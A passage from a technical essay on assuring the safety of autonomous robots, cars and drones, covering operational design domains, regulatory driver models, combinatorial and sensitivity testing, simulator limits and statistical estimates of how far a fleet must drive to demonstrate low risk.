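One objection to exclusions is that a condition sometimes disables the sensor that should detect it. Rain on a camera lens, for example, both creates the danger and hides it. Engineers can sometimes solve this by measuring something easier. They can use air temperature as a substitute for ice, and a weather radar can detect rain before the car reaches it. But a substitute can also rule out safe conditions, as the 3 °C rule will when it keeps the robots indoors on many days without ice. Substitutes also don't help with a patch of oil, or with a lit billboard that resembles a green signal, because nothing easier to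 measure gives warning of them.

When a condition is hard to exclude reliably, engineers can keep it in the model and treat it as rare. The United Nations regulation does this with pedestrians. It allows the system only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. But people do get out of broken-down cars on motorways, and the regulation also requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h.

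### Drones and the area next door

Aviation authorities have gone further and limited how often a machine may leave its permitted area. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes a method for assessing drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator first defines an operational volume, made up of the airspace for the planned flight and a margin in which the drone can recover if it strays. A buffer on the ground surrounds this volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down there. The area beyond the buffer is called the adjacent area.

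Under version 2.0 of the method, no probable failure may take the drone out of its operational volume. The requirement is stricter if, for example, the adjacent area contains a crowd. The chance of leaving the volume must then be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may carry the drone past the buffer. Version 2.5 also defines the extent of the adjacent area as the distance the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 and at most 35 kilometres. The operator of a drone with a top speed of 50 metres per second therefore has to consider who is on the ground up to 9 kilometres away.

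This is more demanding than a list of excluded conditions, because the operator has to consider what happens if the exclusion fails. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year and only just meets the stricter limit would still leave its volume about ten times a year. The drone's boundary is also easier to monitor than that of the car in the rain, because satellite navigation reports the drone's position continuously. But if the navigation has failed, the drone may cross the boundary without detecting it. A separate device that cuts the motors is useful then, provided it does not depend on the same position signal.

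### How often each condition occurs

A vehicle that never leaves its operational design domain (ODD) can still be much riskier in one part of it than in another. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, modelled a car that moves among eight operating conditions. Each condition specifies whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these conditions, but they assumed the failure rates of the car's own software.

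Popov and colleagues then compared the effect of the same failure in different conditions. In one set of calculations, a car that overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000 everywhere had a roughly 0.1% chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours (about a year of non-stop driving). The failure contributed most to serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, and less in fast driving through them. At low speed, where the model counts every accident as minor, the failure contributed more to accidents at intersections than between them. They suggest that developers should first improve the car's perception for fast driving between intersections.

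The mix of conditions stayed the same throughout, so the study does not test what would happen on a different set of roads. But the mix probably explains much of the result. In the recordings, drivers went from fast driving to braking at speed 2,870 times between intersections and only twice inside one, which is very little data for estimating a rate. Several of the possible moves between conditions never occurred, so a model built from the recordings gives those moves zero probability.

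The delivery robot can illustrate what a different mix would do. Suppose it causes 2 injuries per ten million crossings on quiet streets and 42 on busy ones, both within its ODD. In a town where 5% of crossings are busy, the average is

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 42 = 4,$$

which meets the operator's limit of 5. In a town where 20% are busy, the average is

$$0.80 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 42 = 10.$$

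The robot has not changed or left its ODD, but it now causes twice as many injuries as the operator permits. Anyone making a claim about risk therefore has to state the mix of conditions they assume as well as the ODD. Popov and colleagues propose using their kind of model to estimate safety in another country, which would require data on how people drive there.

Conditions also tend to occur together. An operational design domain might permit moderate rain, darkness and worn lane markings after each was tested separately. On a wet night, however, headlights reflect off the road and hide the worn markings. ISO 34503 lets engineers restrict such combinations with conditional entries, such as "moderate rain, but only in daylight", though they have to think of the combination first.

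Engineers could instead permit only the combinations of conditions that the fleet has driven safely many times. They would no longer have to guess which combinations are dangerous, and they could extend the list gradually by using a fleet with a supervisor on board. The operator would lose a lot of service at first, because most detailed combinations are rare. It would also have to decide which conditions to combine. If the list had included rain and darkness but not billboards, the Tallinn robot could have been operating in a permitted combination when it ran the red light.

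### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

Developers also divide events inside the ODD into those the system must handle and those it need not. Under the United Nations regulation, a lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same two tests to decide which critical scenarios a vehicle must handle. A manufacturer may therefore accept a collision in its analysis if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or if even a good driver could not have prevented it.

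The regulation defines "preventable" numerically. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two models to separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios in three kinds of motorway event: a car cutting in, a car swerving out of the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

The first model represents a competent and careful driver with these parameters:

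- The driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.
- The situation counts as dangerous only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.

Suppose the automated car drives at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second until the model driver brakes, by which time it has shrunk by 6.4 metres. It shrinks by another 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and a final 0.7 metres before the speeds match, for a total of 10 metres. If the gap was larger than that when the other car's drift became noticeable, the driver avoids a crash; otherwise, the cars collide.

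The regulation also contains a separate formula for cut-ins. The system has to avoid the collision if the time left before it, with both cars at their current speeds, is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The formula allows a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. Here it gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The formula applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, this moment comes about 0.7 seconds after the drift becomes noticeable. The gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time, so the formula requires the system to avoid the collision if the gap was originally more than 8.5 metres.

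The second driver model anticipates more. With these figures, it identifies a risk as soon as the other car starts to move across and brakes 0.75 seconds later, well before the first model does. The three tests give different answers for the same event:

| Gap when the drift becomes noticeable | First driver model | Cut-in formula | Second driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 metres | Avoids the car | System must avoid it | Avoids the car |
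| 9 metres | Hits it at a relative speed of 14 km/h | System must avoid it | Avoids the car |
| 8 metres | Hits it at a relative speed of 18 km/h | Does not apply | Avoids the car |

Under the regulation, the system should prevent some collisions that a person could not, as in the 9-metre case. At 8 metres the formula no longer applies, and the system has to perform at least as well as a careful driver. The manufacturer may use either driver model as guidance. Only the second model classes the collision as preventable, so the choice of model decides whether the manufacturer has to address it. Both models assume a road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, which means excellent grip. The regulation allows engineers to add friction as a parameter, and they should do so for wet roads.

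The regulation's definitions do not include "foreseeable", and there is no formula for it. The people who decide what is foreseeable are often those who wrote the model. They would have included any event they foresaw, and they may sincerely believe that nobody could have foreseen the events they left out. Hindsight, by contrast, makes events seem more foreseeable than they were. Few people would have listed a billboard behind a traffic light as a hazard before the Tallinn crash, but it is easy to call it foreseeable now.

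Defenders can answer that "reasonably" refers to what a competent outsider would have foreseen. Accident statistics, other companies' incidents and catalogues of hazards help establish this. This standard would catch serious omissions, including the one behind the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Any driver knows that people cross there. But outside records consist mostly of accidents with human drivers, and would not have included a robot mistaking a billboard for a signal.

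Inspection by a regulator is a limited safeguard against omitted hazards. Under the United Nations regulation, the approval authority checks that the analysis covers certain broad subjects, then spot-checks selected hazards. These spot checks can reveal a bad argument about a listed hazard but are unlikely to reveal that a hazard is missing from the list.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase the overall risk compared with manual driving. This test counts all injuries, including those from collisions that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, so it comes closer to measuring the residual risk than the foreseeability test does. But to pass it before the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must estimate how many people will be hurt by events missing from its model.

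## Leaving out factors that tests show to have little influence

Even inside its ODD, a robot can meet far more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. Suppose its engineers list 20 factors, such as the rain, the light, the width of the road and the speed of the nearest car, and allow each of them five values. The number of combinations is

$$5^{20} \approx 95 \text{ trillion}.$$

A computer that simulated one crossing per second would need about three million years to get through them.

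Engineers can keep all 20 factors but test only a small selection of combinations, on the grounds that few failures depend on many factors at once. They can also measure how much each factor changes the outcome and stop varying those that hardly change it. In both cases, they base the omission on test results.

### Testing every pair

Starship's explanation of the Tallinn crash named four conditions, which have 16 combinations if each is either present or absent. Combinatorial testing selects a few tests that together include every combination of values for any two factors. Five tests are enough here, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that no smaller set will do:

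| Test | Dark | Billboard lit | Signals aligned | No traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. A robot that runs the red light whenever it is dark and the billboard is lit will fail tests 4 and 5. But a robot that runs it only when all four conditions hold will pass every test, because no row has a yes in all four columns.

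Testing every pair of values for 20 factors with five values each takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations. Real test sets are larger because some pairs inevitably appear more than once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that a real set may be two or three times the minimum, or 50 to 75 tests here.

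Adding factors requires few extra tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of 34 on-off factors, which have 17 billion combinations of settings, and 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three of them. The number of tests grows much faster as the combinations to be covered get larger. If each factor has five values, engineers need at least 625 tests to cover every combination of values for any four factors, and at least 15,625 for any six.

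### How many factors a failure needs

The argument for stopping at two, four or six factors comes from studies of software failures. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues went through 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data. They counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure, and compared the result with earlier studies. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues collects the figures for six kinds of software:

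| Software | Failures that need one factor | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

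(Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software. The others occurred naturally.)

Testing only pairs of factors would have missed 3% of the failures in medical devices but 47% of those in collision avoidance, so the 2010 guide advises against relying on pairs for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. It reports that in several studies this detected every fault that exhaustive testing found, but that the method offers "no guarantee of finding all defects".

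The figures cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions that caused the failure. A failure that needs nine conditions at once is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is more likely to be among the other 233 recalls, or never to have led to a recall.

The 2004 paper has some evidence against this worry. If failures that require many conditions escape early testing, products in service should have more of them than software under development, but the medical devices had fewer. However, the network security software in the later table was also in service, and its failures were among the hardest to trigger.

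An earlier study examined a system closer to an autonomous robot, the software that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. According to the 2004 paper, testing all pairs of inputs detected over 80% of the flaws that kept the planner from finding a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### Learned perception

The software in the table is conventional. The 2010 guide suggests that its failures need so few factors because most branching points in conventional programs test very few variables. At a branching point, the program's next step depends on a condition such as "if the pressure is below 10". Of 7,685 branching points in five airborne systems, 74% tested a single variable and over 99% tested four or fewer.

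A neural network that detects pedestrians has no such branching points, and rain, dusk and a reflective coat each change many of the pixels it uses. Nothing in its structure prevents a failure from depending on more than six factors. The evidence from conventional software is therefore a poor reason to stop at six for learned perception, though it may still hold for the hand-written code that decides whether the robot goes.

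Combinatorial testing also works best if a bad combination causes a failure every time. In a set of 50 tests for the 20 factors, each pair of values appears about twice on average. If darkness and a lit billboard together cause a camera error once in 100 crossings, the robot will pass both tests 98% of the time. The 2004 paper also warns about software that depends on sequences of events. That warning applies to a robot that has to remember a pedestrian who walked behind a van.

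Covering every pair is still a sensible way to select the first hundred tests, because it spreads them over the whole space instead of clustering them around situations the engineers already had in mind. But it doesn't justify ignoring the untested combinations.

### Values between the tested ones

Testing a continuous quantity at only five values assumes that untested values would give the same result. The toy robot sets off when the nearest car is at least 70 metres away, and needs 4.5 seconds to clear the road. If engineers test car speeds of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 metres per second, the robot passes every time. But at 16 metres per second, a car covers 72 metres in 4.5 seconds and reaches the robot.

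For conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a program treats a group of values alike. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes how to build a "complete" set of tests for the controller of a driverless freight train. Every correct program passes all the tests, and every faulty program fails at least one. This guarantee depends on hypotheses that engineers can check in the source code, such as a maximum number of internal states.

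But the controller in their example receives the obstacle sensor's output as a single 0 or 1, so the guarantee does not cover whether the sensor detects a tree on the track.

### Measuring influence and fixing factors

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Analysts use it to find factors that have almost no effect, then set each of these to one typical value and stop varying it in later tests, which is called factor fixing.

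They often start with a cheap method that the statistician Max Morris published in 1991. The analyst selects a random combination of values, runs the model, increases one factor by a step $\Delta$ and runs it again. The effect of factor $i$ is

$$E_i = \frac{Y(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - Y(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_k)}{\Delta}.$$

The analyst then changes the next factor, continues until each factor has changed once, and repeats the procedure from several other starting points. For 20 factors and 10 starting points, this takes $10 \times 21 = 210$ runs. If a factor's effects are close to zero from every starting point, it is a candidate for being held constant. If its effects differ a lot between starting points, the factor's influence is non-linear or depends on other factors.

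Sobol's total index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is more precise and much more expensive, often taking tens of thousands of runs. It measures the share of the output's variance that involves a given factor, either alone or in combination with others:

$$T_i = \frac{\text{average variance of } Y \text{ when every factor except } X_i \text{ is known}}{\text{total variance of } Y}.$$

If $T_i$ is zero, fixing the factor is harmless. In practice, analysts also fix factors whose index is small but not zero, say below 1%, which can remove the whole danger from the model.

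Suppose $Y$ is the delay in seconds before the robot's brakes respond. Ordinary variation contributes $X_1$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. On one crossing in 10,000 the computer restarts and adds a full second, so $J$ is 1 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0. The delay is

$$Y = X_1 + J.$$

The variance of $X_1$ is $1/12 \approx 0.0833$ and that of $J$ is about 0.0001, so the total index of $J$ is

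$$T_J \approx \frac{0.0001}{0.0834} \approx 0.12\%.$$

An analyst with a threshold of 1% would therefore fix $J$ at 0. But suppose the robot slides in front of a car whenever the delay exceeds 1.2 seconds. Since $X_1$ is never above 1, a delay that long happens only after a restart. The probability of such a delay is $0.0001 \times 0.8 = 0.00008$, or about 800 dangerous delays in ten million crossings, while the model without $J$ has none.

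The index is correct, but it does not show whether the factor can safely be left out. It measures influence on variance, which describes how far the delay usually is from its average, and an event this rare hardly changes that. Engineers should measure a factor's influence on the hazardous outcome instead.

Morris's method would do better here if the analyst moved $J$ from 0 to 1 as often as any other factor, because each move would change the delay by a full second. If the analyst instead drew $J$ from its real distribution, a few hundred runs would almost certainly contain no restart.

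### Influence on the hazardous outcome

The simplest repair is to replace the delay with a new output, $Z$, which is 1 if the delay exceeds 1.2 seconds and 0 otherwise. The total index of $J$ then rises from 0.12% to more than 99.9%, and that of $X_1$ falls from 99.9% to 20%. (The two add up to more than 100% because a dangerous delay needs both a restart and an $X_1$ above 0.2, and each index counts this joint influence.)

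Analysts can also compare the factors in dangerous runs with those in safe runs. Here every dangerous run includes a restart, but only 1 in 50,000 safe runs does. The average of $X_1$ differs much less, at 0.6 in the dangerous runs and 0.5 in the safe ones.

Both methods need dangerous runs to work with, and 100,000 ordinary runs would produce only about eight. Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the analyst simulates a restart in half of 1,000 runs, about 400 of them will have a dangerous delay. Restarts are then 5,000 times too common, so each of these runs counts as only $1/5{,}000$ of a run, and the estimated probability is

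$$\frac{400}{1{,}000 \times 5{,}000} = 0.00008,$$

which is correct. But the analyst has to know that restarts happen, and roughly how often.

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) directly measured influence on a hazardous outcome, which was a car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance by laser) and its neural network missing an object. Two experts drew a diagram of factors that might matter, such as weather, reflections and partly hidden objects. The researchers then used about 20,000 labelled observations, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart, to estimate how often the system missed objects under different conditions. They made separate estimates for each 20-by-10-metre cell of a grid around the car and found that the system performed better close to the car.

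This is more useful for safety than an average error in metres, because a missed object can lead directly to a crash. But the choice of factors depended partly on what data the researchers had. If nobody recorded whether the sensor was dirty, no analysis can show how dirt affected the results.

### Conditions that matter only together

A factor can seem to have little influence in a test only because the other factors happen to have harmless values. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, studied the emergency brake of a test robot that drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary object. To make causes easier to identify, they began by adding one triggering condition at a time to a clear day and a dry road. By their figures, the robot needs about 40 metres to respond and stop.

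Suppose a wet road increases the robot's stopping distance to 46 metres, and the software allows for this by braking earlier. Suppose also that fog reduces the lidar's range to 43 metres. The robot stops in time on a wet road in clear air and on a dry road in fog. On a wet road in fog, it detects the object at 43 metres but needs 46 metres to stop, so it hits the object.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that combines conditions, such as heavy snow and darkness to make "heavy snow during night-time", and treats them as independent. If both conditions limit the same quantity, such as the amount of light, the tool applies the stricter limit. Engineers can easily generate many combinations this way, but the method leaves out effects that only the combination produces, such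 as the glare of headlights on snowflakes.

### Covering a catalogue of scenarios

Under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), developers have to reduce the number of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, but the standard gives them no measure of how well their tests cover the real world. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios for this purpose. They checked whether each method covered roads, road equipment, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects and weather.

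Methods that search for the most dangerous scenario concentrated on moving objects. Roadworks received the least attention overall. None of the automated methods covered everything that probably matters on a real road. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow and a broken bulb in a traffic light. Birkemeyer and colleagues identified these gaps from their own knowledge, and point out that experts could add such items by hand. But writing scenarios this way is too slow for large test programmes.

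They think automated methods could cover a limited ODD, and they recommend combining several. A search for the worst case finds dangerous scenarios but may explore only a small part of the scenario space. Systematically combining scenario elements explores more of the space but isn't directed at dangerous scenarios, and recorded traffic is realistic but limited to what somebody recorded. Using several methods together would probably find more than any single method, but each still works with the elements that somebody has supplied or recorded.

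A coverage figure does not reveal whether elements are missing. The 20 factors with five values have 190 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations, so a full catalogue of pairs has 4,750 entries. A team that tests all of them reports 100% coverage. Suppose somebody then notices billboards and adds them as a 21st factor with five values, one of which is "no billboard". The catalogue gains 500 pairs. If all the tests took place without a billboard, they included 100 of the new pairs, so coverage is now

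$$\frac{4{,}850}{5{,}250} \approx 92\%.$$

The robot was just as vulnerable to billboards when the measured coverage of pairs was 100%. The new figure of 92% is not a good guide to the danger either, because it counts every pair equally. The untested 8% could include pairs that hardly ever occur, or pairs that make the robot cross on a red light.

Coverage is still worth measuring, since a low figure shows that the team has neglected situations on its own list.

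### What the simulator leaves out

Engineers run most of these tests in a simulator, which is itself a model with omissions. If the simulator includes falling rain but not reflections in puddles, heavier rain may hardly affect the robot's simulated camera. An analyst would then give rain a low sensitivity index and stop varying it. Any factor that the simulator ignores will have an index of zero, however dangerous it is on the street.

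In their study of the emergency brake, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues name realistic sensor models as the main difficulty of testing in simulation, because they are complex to build and need a lot of computing power. Birkemeyer and colleagues suspect that some of the gaps in scenario generators exist because simulators cannot represent the missing items. Testers may therefore leave out snow because their simulator cannot represent it, even though no one has argued that snow is harmless.

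Eder and colleagues point out that developers who want simulated tests to count towards certification must justify trusting the simulator as a replica of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers usually do this with a credibility check, in which they repeat some of the simulated tests with the real machine, compare the results, and trust the simulator only under conditions similar to those in which the results agreed.

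Comparing the simulation with real tests can repeat the mistake of relying on averages. Suppose the real camera first detects cars at 80 metres on average and the simulated one at 81, but the real camera misses a car completely on 1 crossing in 1,000 and the simulated one never does. A hundred real crossings would have less than a one in ten chance of revealing this difference. A credibility check should therefore compare how often dangerous errors occur, even though this takes far more real tests.

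When engineers decide which tests to repeat, they should give priority to the factors they are about to drop, because a factor dropped by mistake will be missing from every later simulation. The factors that mattered most in the simulator will stay in later tests, so somebody will probably notice an error in them. If rain seemed harmless in the simulator, for example, the team should take the robot out in the rain before fixing the weather at "dry".

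Even this checks only the factors on the list. A test track has a billboard only if somebody puts one there, so the team also needs to drive on ordinary streets and record every event that the simulator could not have produced. If the team is still recording such events after thousands of kilometres, it will probably find more.

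## Estimating the risk of what has not been seen

A team that drives on ordinary streets can also estimate the risk of injury by counting how often people get hurt, without knowing what caused any of the injuries. The count includes injuries caused by factors the engineers left out of their model. In May 2025, for example, a front wheel came off a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, and the passenger suffered a minor injury. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes and described this one as arguably the most clearly Waymo's fault, though the cause was mechanical. A model of the driving software would probably leave out loose wheels, but a count of injuries per million miles includes this one.

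Counting gives an upper limit on the delivery robot's total risk, but it does not show how much of that risk comes from modelled causes ($R_m$), deliberate omissions ($R_d$) or causes nobody thought of ($R_u$). If the limit is low enough, the operator can make its claim without knowing the three parts.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. For the robot, the four classes might look like this:

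| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car 100 metres away on a dry road | An icy kerb |
| Unknown | A balloon seller whom the robot would avoid, though nobody has considered one | Before the Tallinn crash, a lit billboard behind a red light |

Developers can redesign the robot to deal with the icy kerb, but they have to discover the billboard problem before they can fix it. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to search recorded data for such conditions. The method starts with the same kind of expert diagram as the researchers' study of missed lidar objects, and a program selects scenes with more surprising results than the diagram can explain. The experts search these scenes for a cause they had left out, such as dense traffic, add it to the diagram and check whether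 the number of surprising scenes falls. They may also find no cause and attribute the scene to chance.

Whether an error is hazardous can depend on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the example of a car's obstacle detector. If the detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, but if it keeps missing the obstacle, the car may crash. A developer who counts every missed frame as a dangerous event will therefore estimate the risk poorly, even with plenty of data.

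No search can rule out unknown hazardous scenarios, and ISO 21448 does not require manufacturers to do so. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer instead sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and must show that the residual risk from these scenarios meets it. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period.

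### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a fleet causes $\lambda$ deaths per mile on average, and each death is independent of the others. Divide a distance $d$ into $n$ short stretches, each with a chance of about $\lambda d/n$ of a death. The chance that the fleet completes all of them without a death is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda d}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-\lambda d} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}.$$

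To have 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the operator needs a distance so long that a fleet with a rate of $\lambda$ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

$$e^{-\lambda d} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers there caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which shortens the distance to 224 million miles. (The test gets easier when people drive worse.)

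By the same formula, the 4,000 or so trouble-free passes that Starship reported for the Tallinn junction show with 95% confidence only that the chance of trouble was below 3 in 4,000, or about 1 in 1,300 per crossing. To support the toy robot's limit of 5 injuries per ten million crossings, its operator would need 6 million crossings without an injury. A hundred robots that each cross 200 streets a day could complete these in 300 days, so the method is practical for a robot that seldom kills anyone, provided its operator accepts a limit on injuries alone.

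A fleet with an unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This does not mean that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safe enough. Good fleets also often fail. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet that is twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have only a 22% chance of driving that distance without a death.

The operator cannot just extend the test after a death, because that gives a bad fleet another chance to pass by luck. It can allow for one death if it decides this before the test starts, but the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

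The formula for a failure-free distance in ISO 21448 is the same, but its worked example uses 67% confidence, which corresponds to about 100 million miles at the 1.09 rate. A demand for 99% would raise this to more than 420 million, or about 4.2 times as far. (Betschinske and colleagues give the factor as 4.6, which would be correct if the example used 63%.)

### What a clean record predicts

Two papers set out the limits of this approach for software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures. By the formula above, testing such a system would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying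 the small chances that each version fails. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing this would take about as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what somebody should predict after a period with no failures. They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior (a set of probabilities that describes what somebody believed before the test) and update it with the results. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of surviving a further distance $d$ after a clean record of $d_0$ is

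$$\frac{d_0}{d_0 + d}.$$

After 275 million miles without a death, the chance of driving another 275 million without one is 50%. The operator can be 95% confident of no deaths for only the next 14.5 million miles.

The result depends on the prior. Betschinske and colleagues describe an alternative, Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also regard as uninformative but which gives more weight to rates near zero. Using it reduces the distance needed for 95% confidence from 275 million miles to about 176 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

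In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, instead of choosing a full prior. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than $T$, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before the test, the design work gives them confidence $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than $G$, a tenth of $T$. The worst case is that the rate is exactly $G$ if they are right, and only just above $T$ if they are wrong, because a barely unacceptable fleet is the hardest to expose. After $d$ miles without a death, their confidence that the fleet is acceptable is at least

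$$\frac{\theta e^{-Gd}}{\theta e^{-Gd} + (1 - \theta)e^{-Td}}.$$

Setting this to 95% gives the following distances:

| Confidence before the test ($\theta$) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 200 million fewer miles of driving than Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that 90% usually comes from an analysis based on a model that may be incomplete. The method still depends on the model, though it shows how many miles of driving the assessor is replacing with trust in the model.

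### Shortening the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving required, using automatic emergency braking as their main example. The hazard there is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. They rated each approach on whether its effect could be calculated, what could invalidate its result, what it still lacked before anyone could use it, and how much engineers had to know about the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective. Several approaches looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

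One way to estimate the risk of a rare harm is to count a more frequent event that can lead to it. Suppose that when a car brakes for no reason, another car is close behind in 1 case in 5, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 1 of 10 such cases, and half of those crashes hurt somebody. Unnecessary braking then causes an injury 1 time in 100. The limit on unnecessary braking can therefore be 100 times the limit on injuries, so the test needs only a hundredth of the distance. But if drivers on wet roads fail to avoid a crash in 1 case in 4 instead of 1 in 10, a car that passes the test can injure people at 2.5 times the allowed rate.

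Another approach is to test redundant parts, such as a camera and a lidar, separately. Engineers can check each part's claimed failure rate much faster than the claimed rate at which both fail together, but they have to rule out shared causes of failure, the problem Butler and Finelli raised.

Sequential testing lets the operator check results as they arrive and stop once the results are clear enough. This helps when there are a few failures, because the operator does not have to restart after each one, but it does little to shorten a test without failures. At 99% confidence, the version that Betschinske and colleagues examined could reduce the ordinary test distance only if the operator accepted a more than roughly 92% chance of rejecting a fleet that was good enough.

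Teams can also have their fleets drive mostly on difficult routes and correct the estimate for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this with real test drives. As in a simulator, the correction works only for situations whose normal frequency the team knows.

These methods require fewer test miles because they add assumptions about how the system fails or what it will encounter. The assumptions may be good, but testing over many miles was attractive because it required so few.

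### How often something new turns up

Developers can learn about the unseen from the variety of events in their records. Capture-recapture, which compares two teams' hazard lists, estimates how many kinds of hazard are missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet:

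$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of events}}.$$

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 triggering events, and 120 of them are each the only recorded event of their kind. The estimate is $120/10{,}000 = 1.2\%$.

We can see why this works by shuffling the 10,000 events and looking at the last one. It is of a kind not found among the other 9,999 only if that kind appears once in the whole set. That is true of 120 events, so the chance is 1.2%. The next event on the road should be new about as often, provided that it comes from the same mixture of conditions.

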